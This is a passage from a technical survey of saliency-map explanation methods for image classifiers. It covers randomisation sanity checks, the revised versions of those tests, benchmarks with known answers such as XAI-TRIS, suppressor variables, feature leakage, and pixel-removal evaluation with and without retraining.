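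The added function needn't have anything to do with the input. If $t$ is a picture of a teapot, adding $\langle x, t \rangle$ to every score puts the same teapot into every gradient map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated something similar with Grad-CAM. It altered a trained network, VGG19, so that heat maps based on the class scores always highlighted the upper left corner of the image. Heat maps based on the probabilities stayed the same. (For a photograph of a football, the unaltered heat maps highlighted the lines on the grass.)

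Someone could object that these alterations are sabotage and that ordinary training wouldn't produce them. But an ordinary classifier can contain such a term. Consider one that compares the input with the average image $\mu_i$ of each class and computes the score

$$S_i(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \mu_i\|^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 + \langle x, \mu_i \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_i\|^2$$

The term $-\|x\|^2/2$ is the same for every class, so leaving it out gives a linear classifier with identical probabilities. Both versions are natural ways to write the same classifier. With averages of (0.5, −0.5) for class A and (−0.5, 0.5) for class B, the scores again differ by $x_1 - x_2$. For A, the linear version has the gradient map (0.5, −0.5), whose cosine with the input is 0.20. The version with distances has the map $\mu_A - x = (-2.5, -2.5)$, whose cosine is −0.98, or 0.98 after taking absolute values.

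Since the softmax probabilities don't determine the common term, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradient maps of trained networks show any structure. They hypothesised that the class scores also act as a rough model of the images. If we read $\exp(S_i(x))$ as proportional to the probability of image $x$ within class $i$, the gradient of $S_i$ shows how to change the image to make it more typical of that class. The map has recognisable structure if this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

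To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that improved or worsened the implicit model. They then generated images from each network by starting with random pixels and following the gradient of a class score. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.5 per cent of images from an ordinary network, 72.8 per cent from one with an improved implicit model and 16.4 per cent from one with a worsened implicit model. A simple penalty on the size of the gradient gave the highest rate, 80.1 per cent, which they hadn't expected.

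The gradient maps became clearer when the implicit model improved and noisier when it worsened. But the network with the worsened model classified more photographs correctly than the one with the improved model (74.9 per cent against 72.2), so clearer maps didn't indicate a more accurate classifier. Although the experiment supports the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces a reasonable implicit model.

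The fidelity of such a map depends on what it is supposed to explain. The map (31, 19) correctly describes how the score of 66 responds to small changes in the input. It is misleading only as an explanation of why the model chose A over B. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of individual class scores to interpret a classifier.

One alternative is the gradient of a probability:

$$\nabla p_i = p_i \Big( \nabla S_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j \Big)$$

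Any function added to all the scores cancels inside the brackets. In the example, the map for A is (0.20, −0.20) with or without the added term. But the gradient is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so small irregularities from training can dominate it. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the same problem for the gradient of the loss. They add that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss itself.

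The gradient of the difference between two scores avoids the common term and doesn't shrink when the network is certain. In the example, it is (1, −1) for both versions of the model. But multiplying it by the input and taking absolute values again gives the map (3, 2).

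## Experiments that randomise the model or its labels

The mathematics suggests that some saliency methods produce a picture of the input regardless of what the network has learned. One way to test this is to destroy what the network has learned and compute the map again. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers now call this kind of experiment a sanity check or a randomisation test.

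### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9 per cent of test images. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layer that outputs the class scores down towards the layer that receives the image. After each step they computed a new saliency map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. In a variant of the test, they randomised only one layer. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

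In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained networks to reproduce over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the label of each picture, and its guesses for new pictures are no better than chance. They then compared the saliency maps from such a network with those from a network trained on the true labels.

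Suppose a saliency map outlines the gazelle in a photograph, and the map stays the same after someone randomises every weight in the network. The map is then no evidence that the trained network recognises gazelles by their outline, because the random network gives the same map and can't recognise gazelles at all. At most, the map reflects the photograph and the architecture that the two networks share. Adebayo and colleagues give a similar example for labels. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't explain how the scans relate to their diagnoses.

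A map that changes when the weights are randomised must depend on them somehow, but it may still describe them wrongly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore presents passing the test as a necessary condition, which even the simplest method should satisfy.

### Results by method

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network, however many layers were random. They also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided-backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from the map for a completely random copy.

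The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the similarity measure. For a photograph of a bird, randomising several blocks of layers left the bird's outline visible in the maps. Spearman correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values, and SSIM also stayed high. With the signs kept, Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

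In the label test, gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided-backpropagation maps changed this time, but still gave positive importance to most of the digit. In integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, signs changed but the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised random labels.

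These tests compare one map with another, not with the input, but the two kinds of similarity are connected. If the maps before and after randomisation each have a cosine of $s$ with the image, where $s$ is positive, their cosine with each other must satisfy

$$\cos(E_{\text{trained}}, E_{\text{random}}) \ge 2s^2 - 1$$

because the angle between the maps can't exceed the sum of their angles to the image. For $s = 0.95$, the lower limit is about 0.80. A method whose maps always closely resemble the input therefore can't change much when the weights do.

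Sixt and colleagues later applied the weight test to more methods that alter the rules of backpropagation. All except DeepLIFT failed, which was consistent with the team's convergence experiments. For some versions of LRP, randomising the last layer only reversed the sign of the whole map. To avoid counting this as a real change, they also compared the original map with an inverted copy of the new one and used the higher of the two SSIM scores.

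### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps for the same photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps by SSIM, and these were the same methods whose maps had barely changed when the model's weights were randomised.

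The edge detector's output also highlighted features that seemed relevant to the predicted class. In a photograph of a bird against a plain background, most of the edges belong to the bird, so an edge map appears to show that the network based its prediction on the bird. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. Because an edge detector can produce a recognisable outline in the right place without using the network, such an outline isn't evidence of how the network works.

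A further comparison used a photograph with everything except the edges removed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as those for the original photograph. This was taken as a sign that saliency methods mostly use the edges of an image, but it could also happen if the network itself relied mainly on edges, in which case an accurate map would stay the same too. The comparison with random weights is better evidence because a random network has no learned preference for edges.

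### Signs and black pixels

An earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that explanations of random and trained networks were visually and quantitatively similar. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped develop integrated gradients, objected in a short reply that the similarity for that method came from how the study had measured it.

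With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an importance of exactly 0, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps for the same digit therefore agree about which pixels are least important, whatever the networks compute. Suppose that a share $f$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the absolute importances of the others are unrelated. In a large image, the Spearman correlation is then approximately

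$$\frac{3f}{3f + (1 - f)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 if half the pixels are zero and 0.98 if 80 per cent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect with random numbers, where the correlation exceeded 0.8 when half the values were zero.

They then recalculated the correlation for 50 MNIST images, using only the pixels that weren't black. It fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and stayed there. The remaining correlation came from the multiplication by the input, which both maps share. Multiplying the images by unrelated random vectors gave almost the same value, 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

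Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative importances shown separately. In these maps, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly switched from positive to negative as more of the network became random. The sum of the importances also approached zero, because the random network no longer gave a high score to the original label. Ordinary heat maps hide this change in the sum because programs rescale each map before displaying it.

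The later version of the study reports correlations both with and without signs, so little disagreement remains about the numbers. Integrated gradients passes the test if the explanation is the list of signed importances, but a viewer who sees only a heat map of absolute values may be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that careless displays can lose information.

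In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the effect comes from multiplying by $x - \bar{x}$. They computed integrated gradients with and without this factor while randomising an Inception network from the top down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the multiplied maps. On MNIST networks trained with random labels, the unmultiplied maps contained almost no trace of the digit.

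Without the input factor, the importances no longer add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. Leaving it out also does not help guided backpropagation, which never multiplies by the input and fails for a different reason. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps both ways to see how much of the structure comes from the input.

They found a different pattern in text when they used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and they added up the importances over each list to get one importance per word. After randomisation, the median cosine between old and new explanations was close to zero with or without the multiplication. The numbers in such a list don't form a picture, and positive and negative importances tend to cancel in the sum. Integrated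 gradients can therefore appear insensitive to the weights with photographs but sensitive with sentences.

### Tasks that make the test too easy or too hard

An MNIST image contains only a digit. An accurate map for a trained network should mark that digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to it, so the two networks' maps can look alike even if both are accurate. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suggest that it may extend to ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

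In their analysis, the task is a confounder, a factor that influences both of the things whose relation someone wants to study. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images appear in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the trained network $M_t$ with a random network $M'$ on every task $t$ from which an image $x$ could have come, weighted by the probability of each task:

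$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( E(x; M_t) - E(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

In one experiment, the bottom half of about half the MNIST images was deleted, and a network was trained to detect the deletion. The same intact digit could be an input to this task or to ordinary digit recognition. The guided-backpropagation maps of trained and random networks were nearly the same on digit recognition but clearly different on the deletion task.

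Yona and Greenfeld also built pictures from pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. After training, it classified about 77 per cent of the test pairs correctly. For a picture of an espresso and a baboon, both gradient and guided-backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network and for a network without the additional training highlighted both.

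This is good evidence that guided-backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that they explain the choice between classes. Neither baboons nor payphones were possible answers in this task, so a map of everything the network had learned to detect would also leave out the baboon. Separating these possibilities would require a picture containing two objects that the network can classify, with a map for each. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with VGG-16, guided-backpropagation maps for two classes differed much less than gradient maps did, which suggests that the method would do badly on such a test.

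*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a related explanation for the strange behaviour of methods with altered backpropagation rules in sanity checks. It argues that their maps represent the information in the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each input feature. It also notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations, where a network relies on something that happens to accompany the correct answer. A method could therefore help show what a network responds to, even if it can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

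### Random maps get the best scores

If a large change in the map counts as a good result, a program that ignores the network and draws random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score. When Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures, two unrelated random maps had an average SSIM of only 0.0002.

Binder, Weber and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They fix the average values of two maps $A$ and $B$ and assume that their covariance isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is no greater than

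$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $C_2$ is the small constant from the SSIM formula. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so it reaches the minimum without containing any information about the model. Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem, because they prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared error between rescaled maps.

Computing the map twice for the same network would detect a program that draws new random numbers each time, but not one that seeds its random number generator with the network's weights. The second program would always give the same map for the same network and a completely different one after the slightest change to the weights. Its maps would depend on every weight, yet nobody could learn anything about the network from them.

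The gradient map of a deep network is a real derivative, so it isn't noise in this sense. But gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply that their statistics resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why gradient methods do well in the test. The ranking of methods was very different when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP then did better than gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

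### Parts of the model that stay the same

Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map may have to stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers still process the image as before. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, neither the original network nor the randomised one can respond to it, so an accurate map must give that pixel zero importance for both networks. In one of their tests with VGG-16, a lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant after they randomised the top layers.

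Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose that ten units have an output of 10 and ten others an output of 1, and that a random unit in the next layer adds up all twenty outputs with independent normal weights. If the total contribution of the strong units is positive, the probability that the weak units contribute more is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan(10) \approx 0.03$$

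Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of such a network, ResNet-34. The new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, so an accurate explanation should have changed little. A method that produced a completely different map would have exaggerated the change in the model.

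This objection applies mainly to tests that randomise only part of a network. Guided backpropagation also failed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights, which left no learned lower layers. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies to that test, because even a random network can respond to the only object in a picture.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can detect whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They don't reject the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues had presented their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a final verdict on existing methods.

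### Revised tests

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, used a pass-or-fail threshold of 0.99 SSIM, based on an earlier scale that relates SSIM to how similar people find two images. They randomised one layer at a time in five networks and averaged $1 - \text{SSIM}$ over all layers and 900 ImageNet photographs. A method passed if the average was at least 0.01. All seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, although these two had the lowest scores on three of the networks.

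The threshold is very lenient. Two images with an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 have "good" similarity on the scale that Sriram and Conati used, but the test counts them as different. Averaging across layers makes the test even easier to pass. If the map stays identical for nine of a network's ten layers, an SSIM of 0.8 for the tenth gives an average difference of 0.02, which is enough to pass.

Sriram and Conati also report that the 2018 study used a flawed implementation of guided backpropagation. They cite Sixt and colleagues' paper for this, to which Adebayo had referred them. A coding error can't account for the whole result, however, because Sixt and colleagues used a different software package and still found that guided-backpropagation maps stayed identical when they randomised the last layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists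 guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks.

The outcome can also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture and singled out one, EfficientDet-D0, for high-quality explanations that passed.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test itself in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One revision reduces noise by averaging both maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before computing SSIM. The averaging made gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights but hardly affected guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise contributed to the gap, but most of the gap remained.

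Their other revision doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the importances in each map into $B$ bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low if most importances fall into a few bins and highest if they are spread evenly over all of them. Hedström and colleagues expect a fully randomised network to have a more complex, less informative map, so they measure the relative rise in entropy:

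$$q = \frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}}) - \xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

If 80 per cent of a trained network's importances lie in one bin and 20 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.50. If the random network's importances are spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and $q$ is about 1.8. An edge detector gives $q = 0$ because its map stays the same when the network is randomised. A program that draws random numbers also scores about 0, because its maps are equally disordered before and after. SSIM would have given these two programs opposite results.

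But the histogram ignores the position of each pixel. If a map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), the most important pixel moves to the opposite end, but the entropy stays the same and $q$ is 0. So a method could respond correctly to a change in the model and still get the same score as an edge detector.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten saliency methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. None was consistently best, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Random maps generally did worse than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them by a small margin. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the model was randomised, so all ten methods passed a simple yes-or-no test.

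They also checked how reliable the tests were by adding small and large disturbances to the images and networks. A reliable test should give stable results after a small disturbance and different results after a large one. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of the revised tests had the highest average in each of 16 comparisons, but no average exceeded 0.74 and many of the differences were small. The revisions are probably an improvement, but they don't provide a ranking by fidelity.

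### Similarity to the input and dependence on the weights

A map's resemblance to the input, its dependence on the weights and its fidelity can occur in different combinations. For the linear classifiers in this table, the input is (3, 4):

| Map | Similarity to the input | Changes if the weights are random | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector's drawing | visible outline | no | none |
| Random numbers generated from the weights | about 0 | yes | none |
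| Gradient map of a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) | cosine 1 | yes | exact |
| Gradient map of a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) | cosine 0.18 | yes | exact |

High similarity to the input isn't evidence of fidelity, because the edge detector produces a drawing that resembles the photograph without using a model. Low similarity isn't evidence of fidelity either, because random numbers also look unlike the input. The randomisation test can identify the edge detector's drawing as uninformative, but it can't distinguish the random numbers from the two exact gradient maps.

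## Tests against known answers and by removing pixels

A randomisation test can show that a saliency map doesn't depend on the model, but not that the map is correct. To test correctness, researchers either use images in which they know which pixels matter, or remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the model does. Some of these experiments also score the output of an edge filter, or the image itself, as if it were a saliency map. Both controls resemble the input and use no model. If a saliency method scores no better than these controls, the experiment gives no evidence that the method is better than copying parts of the image.

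### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built sets of 40,000 small greyscale images, each containing one or two tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. In most of the sets, an image is a weighted sum of a slightly blurred shape $a$ and a background $\eta$:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, \eta$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the shape stand out more. In the simplest task, a network must tell a T at the top left from an L at the bottom right. In the rotation task, a single T or L can appear anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both are lighter or darker together. The background is independent noise at every pixel, blurred noise, or a photograph from ImageNet.

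The correct answer is the set $\mathcal{F}$ of pixels that belong to the shape. Clark and colleagues trained linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers, required an average accuracy of at least 80 per cent, and computed maps with 16 saliency methods. They added four controls that use no model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random numbers, and a copy of the image rectified to have no negative values.

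One of their scores is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the shape:

$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} |E_i|}{\sum_i |E_i|}$$

A network may use only part of the shape, and a map that marks only this part still scores 1. A map of ones, which would get the highest AVX score in the ADVISE protocol, scores only the share of the image that the shape covers. Another score, based on the earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance must move across the image to turn the map into the shape. A third, precision, takes the top-ranked pixels, as many as there are in the shape, and counts how many lie on the shape.

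With blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the saliency methods on both the rotation task and the XOR task. On the rotation task, it had the best score for the fully connected network and nearly the best for the convolutional one. The copy of the image did better on precision when the shape stood out strongly. But most saliency methods beat the controls on precision for most combinations of network and task, and no method was best throughout.

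The Laplace filter probably succeeds largely because of how Clark and colleagues made the images. It responds to the second derivative of brightness, which at the centre of a blurred spot is inversely proportional to the square of the spot's width. They blurred the shapes with a width of 1.5 pixels and the backgrounds with a width of 10 pixels. For spots of equal brightness, the filter therefore responds $(10 / 1.5)^2 \approx 44$ times as strongly in the shape as in the background.

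Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rotation task. To reach 80 per cent accuracy, they had to make the shapes much more visible than objects usually are in real photographs. With blurred backgrounds, $\alpha$ was 0.375 for this task and 0.02 for the simplest one.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) repeated parts of the benchmark in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tuning each saliency method's settings for each set of images. On the rotation task with blurred backgrounds, the edge filters still matched or beat PatternLocal, the paper's new method, which clearly beat the other saliency methods. On brain scans with artificial lesions, both edge filters failed in the examples shown, because the lesions had no clear edges. An edge filter can therefore beat saliency methods on one set of images and fail on another, depending on whether the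 informative region has sharp borders.

### Suppressor variables

The blurred backgrounds also make the benchmark harder and affect what its scores mean, because they contain *suppressor variables*, features that carry no information about the class but that a model can use to cancel noise. For example, part of a photograph's background might show how strong the light is. The strength of the light doesn't indicate which object is in the picture, but a model that corrects for it can recognise the object more reliably.

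Gjølbye and colleagues explain suppressors with the model from the two-feature example, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. Let $s$ be a signal whose sign determines the class, and $d$ an unrelated disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The second feature contains only the disturbance. Subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best model gives the two features weights of 1 and −1. The input (3, 2) corresponds to a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 2.

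Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that the disturbance has twice the standard deviation of the signal. With both features, the model is always right. With only the first, its best strategy is to use the sign of $x_1$, which is right about 65 per cent of the time. The second feature alone gives 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance, but adding it to the first raises accuracy from about 65 to 100 per cent.

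The gradient map, (1, −1), shows how the model uses the features. To find out which features are related to the class, we can instead compute the covariance of each feature with the model's output, as Haufe and co-workers proposed for linear models in 2014. This gives a map proportional to (1, 0), because the disturbance is unrelated to the signal.

| Map | Values | What it describes | Cosine with the input (3, 2) |
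|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, −1) | the model's response to each feature | 0.20 |
| Covariance with the output | (1, 0) | each feature's relation to the class | 0.83 |
| Absolute gradient × input | (3, 2) | neither | 1 |

The covariance map resembles the input more than the gradient map does, but it has lower fidelity because it assigns no importance to a feature even though every change to that feature alters the output. The map that most resembles the input is wrong on both questions.

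Both questions are legitimate. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A map that highlights the unaffected region would mislead a doctor looking for the source of the seizures, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if the probe there fails would need that map.

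Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class or the data's designer built in such an association, and they argue that users often expect this of an explanation. A map therefore scores lower on their benchmark if it highlights a suppressor, even if the model relies on that suppressor. In most cases, saliency methods did score worse with blurred backgrounds than with independent noise. We would expect this if the maps described the model accurately, but inaccurate maps could also have caused it. The Laplace filter's better scores show that it found the shapes, but the saliency methods may still have described the networks accurately.

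### Feature leakage

A model can also be sensitive to uninformative parts of an image when the informative feature changes position from image to image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to test this. Each image contains a handwritten digit and a block without class information, one above the other in random order. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the block as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, because importance leaks into a place where the digit appears in other images. The leakage disappeared when they always put the digit at the top, and it was much weaker in adversarially trained networks.

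Leakage can arise even with a linear classifier. Suppose an image has two places, one containing +1 or −1 depending on the class and the other containing 0. The classifier $S(x) = x_1 + x_2$ is always right. For the image (1, 0), its gradient map is (1, 1), which marks the empty place as strongly as the informative one. The map correctly shows that changing either place would change the score, but not that only the first place contributed to the score for this image.

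Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the right answer, (1, 0), only because the uninformative block has a brightness of 0. If its brightness is 5 and the classifier subtracts 5 from the score, the image becomes (1, 5) and gradient × input also gives (1, 5), so the uninformative block gets five times the importance of the informative one.

The results for adversarially trained networks support using their gradient maps to find an informative region. They don't show that the maps of ordinary networks are inaccurate, since a gradient map is exact for both kinds.

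### Inputs that can't matter

The benchmarks so far use images, in which neighbouring pixels are related. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided this by using short lists of independent inputs. They defined the class with logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR, so they could work out every minimal set of inputs that determines the class. If the class is "$x_1$ AND $x_2$", for instance, both inputs are needed to establish that it is true, but one false input is enough to establish that it is false.

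They also added inputs that have no effect on the class, and called them a *non-informative baseline*. (This is unrelated to the baseline image of integrated gradients.) A map fails if any necessary input has a lower importance than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are necessary and $x_3$ is irrelevant, the map (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) fails because $x_3$ scores higher than $x_2$. This test doesn't require assuming that an importance of 0 means "irrelevant", an assumption that many methods violate. In earlier work with the same kind of data, Schwenke and Atzmueller found that many methods gave irrelevant inputs importances that were above zero or varied strongly. None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario.

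A map that copies the absolute values of the input can also pass this check. In many of the datasets, every input is either −1 or 1, so such a map is 1 everywhere and ranks no necessary input below an irrelevant one. Schwenke and Atzmueller also use other measures, including one that masks the low-ranked inputs and checks whether the rest still determine the class.

Schwenke and Atzmueller focus on networks that classified every test example correctly, but perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network doesn't use the irrelevant inputs. They also trained random forests for comparison, and these gave the irrelevant inputs relatively high importance on some of the smaller datasets. They couldn't explain this and mention that it might also limit the evaluation of the neural networks.

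### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

With ordinary photographs, researchers test whether the pixels with the highest importance make a difference. They replace these pixels with a neutral value, a few at a time, and record the network's confidence $f$ after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a common way to summarise the result over $L$ steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images:

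$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L + 1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the AOPC after two steps is (0.4 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.33. A higher value suggests that the map highlighted pixels that mattered to the prediction.

However, the network may fail on a photograph full of grey dots simply because it saw no such images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original loss didn't come from missing information.

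The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test computes a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. At each percentage, it trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A map is rated better the more accuracy falls.

Hooker and colleagues used random rankings and a Sobel edge filter as controls that every saliency method should outperform. On ImageNet and two other photograph datasets, one of food and one of birds, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two methods, both related to SmoothGrad, did far better than random. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, computes the variance of the noisy maps.

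#### What the retrained network can tell us

The maps describe the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, either the original network didn't need the pixels or other pixels contain the same information.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, which they generated from a signal $z$, a shared disturbance $\eta$ and small independent noise $\varepsilon$:

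$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\, \eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The class is the sign of $z$. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 features first, which is the order the worst possible map would give. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began to remove the four informative features. They took this as evidence for retraining, since a useless ranking should get a bad score.

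This result has another interpretation, because the 12 features are suppressors. They contain the same disturbance $\eta$ as the four informative features, and a least-squares model generally gives them some weight to subtract it. Removing them without retraining lowers accuracy because the model was using them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features. Retraining therefore correctly shows which features are needed for prediction, but testing without it better shows which features the original model used.

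Retraining creates a further problem for maps that resemble their input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the removed pixels as a clue. Suppose a map copies an image of a white 7 on a black background. Replacing the highest-ranked pixels with grey leaves a grey 7 on black, which a new network can classify as easily as the original image. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the map gets a bad score, even if the original network relied on those pixels.

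Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that negative importances cause a similar error. ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with large negative importances stay in the image, and these pixels can be informative. Suppose an animal's horns raise the score for "gazelle" by 1 and the score for "impala" by 3, and both scores would otherwise be 0. The horns lower the probability of "gazelle" from 0.50 to 0.12, so their importance for that probability is negative, although they raise the score for "gazelle". After ROAR has removed everything else, a new network can learn to recognise gazelles by their horns.

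In one of their examples, integrated gradients did better than random removal when pixels were removed in order of the absolute value of their importance. Squared maps and variances contain no negative values, which may partly explain why Hooker and colleagues' two successful methods did well.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest. To stay closer to the original network, they also retrain only its last layer. They then compare the accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with the accuracy after removing the pixels that have the largest absolute importances. A large difference means that the map separates useful pixels from useless ones. On ImageNet, they obtained these differences for a ResNet50 and a Swin Transformer:

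| Method | ResNet50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 30.07 | 30.05 |

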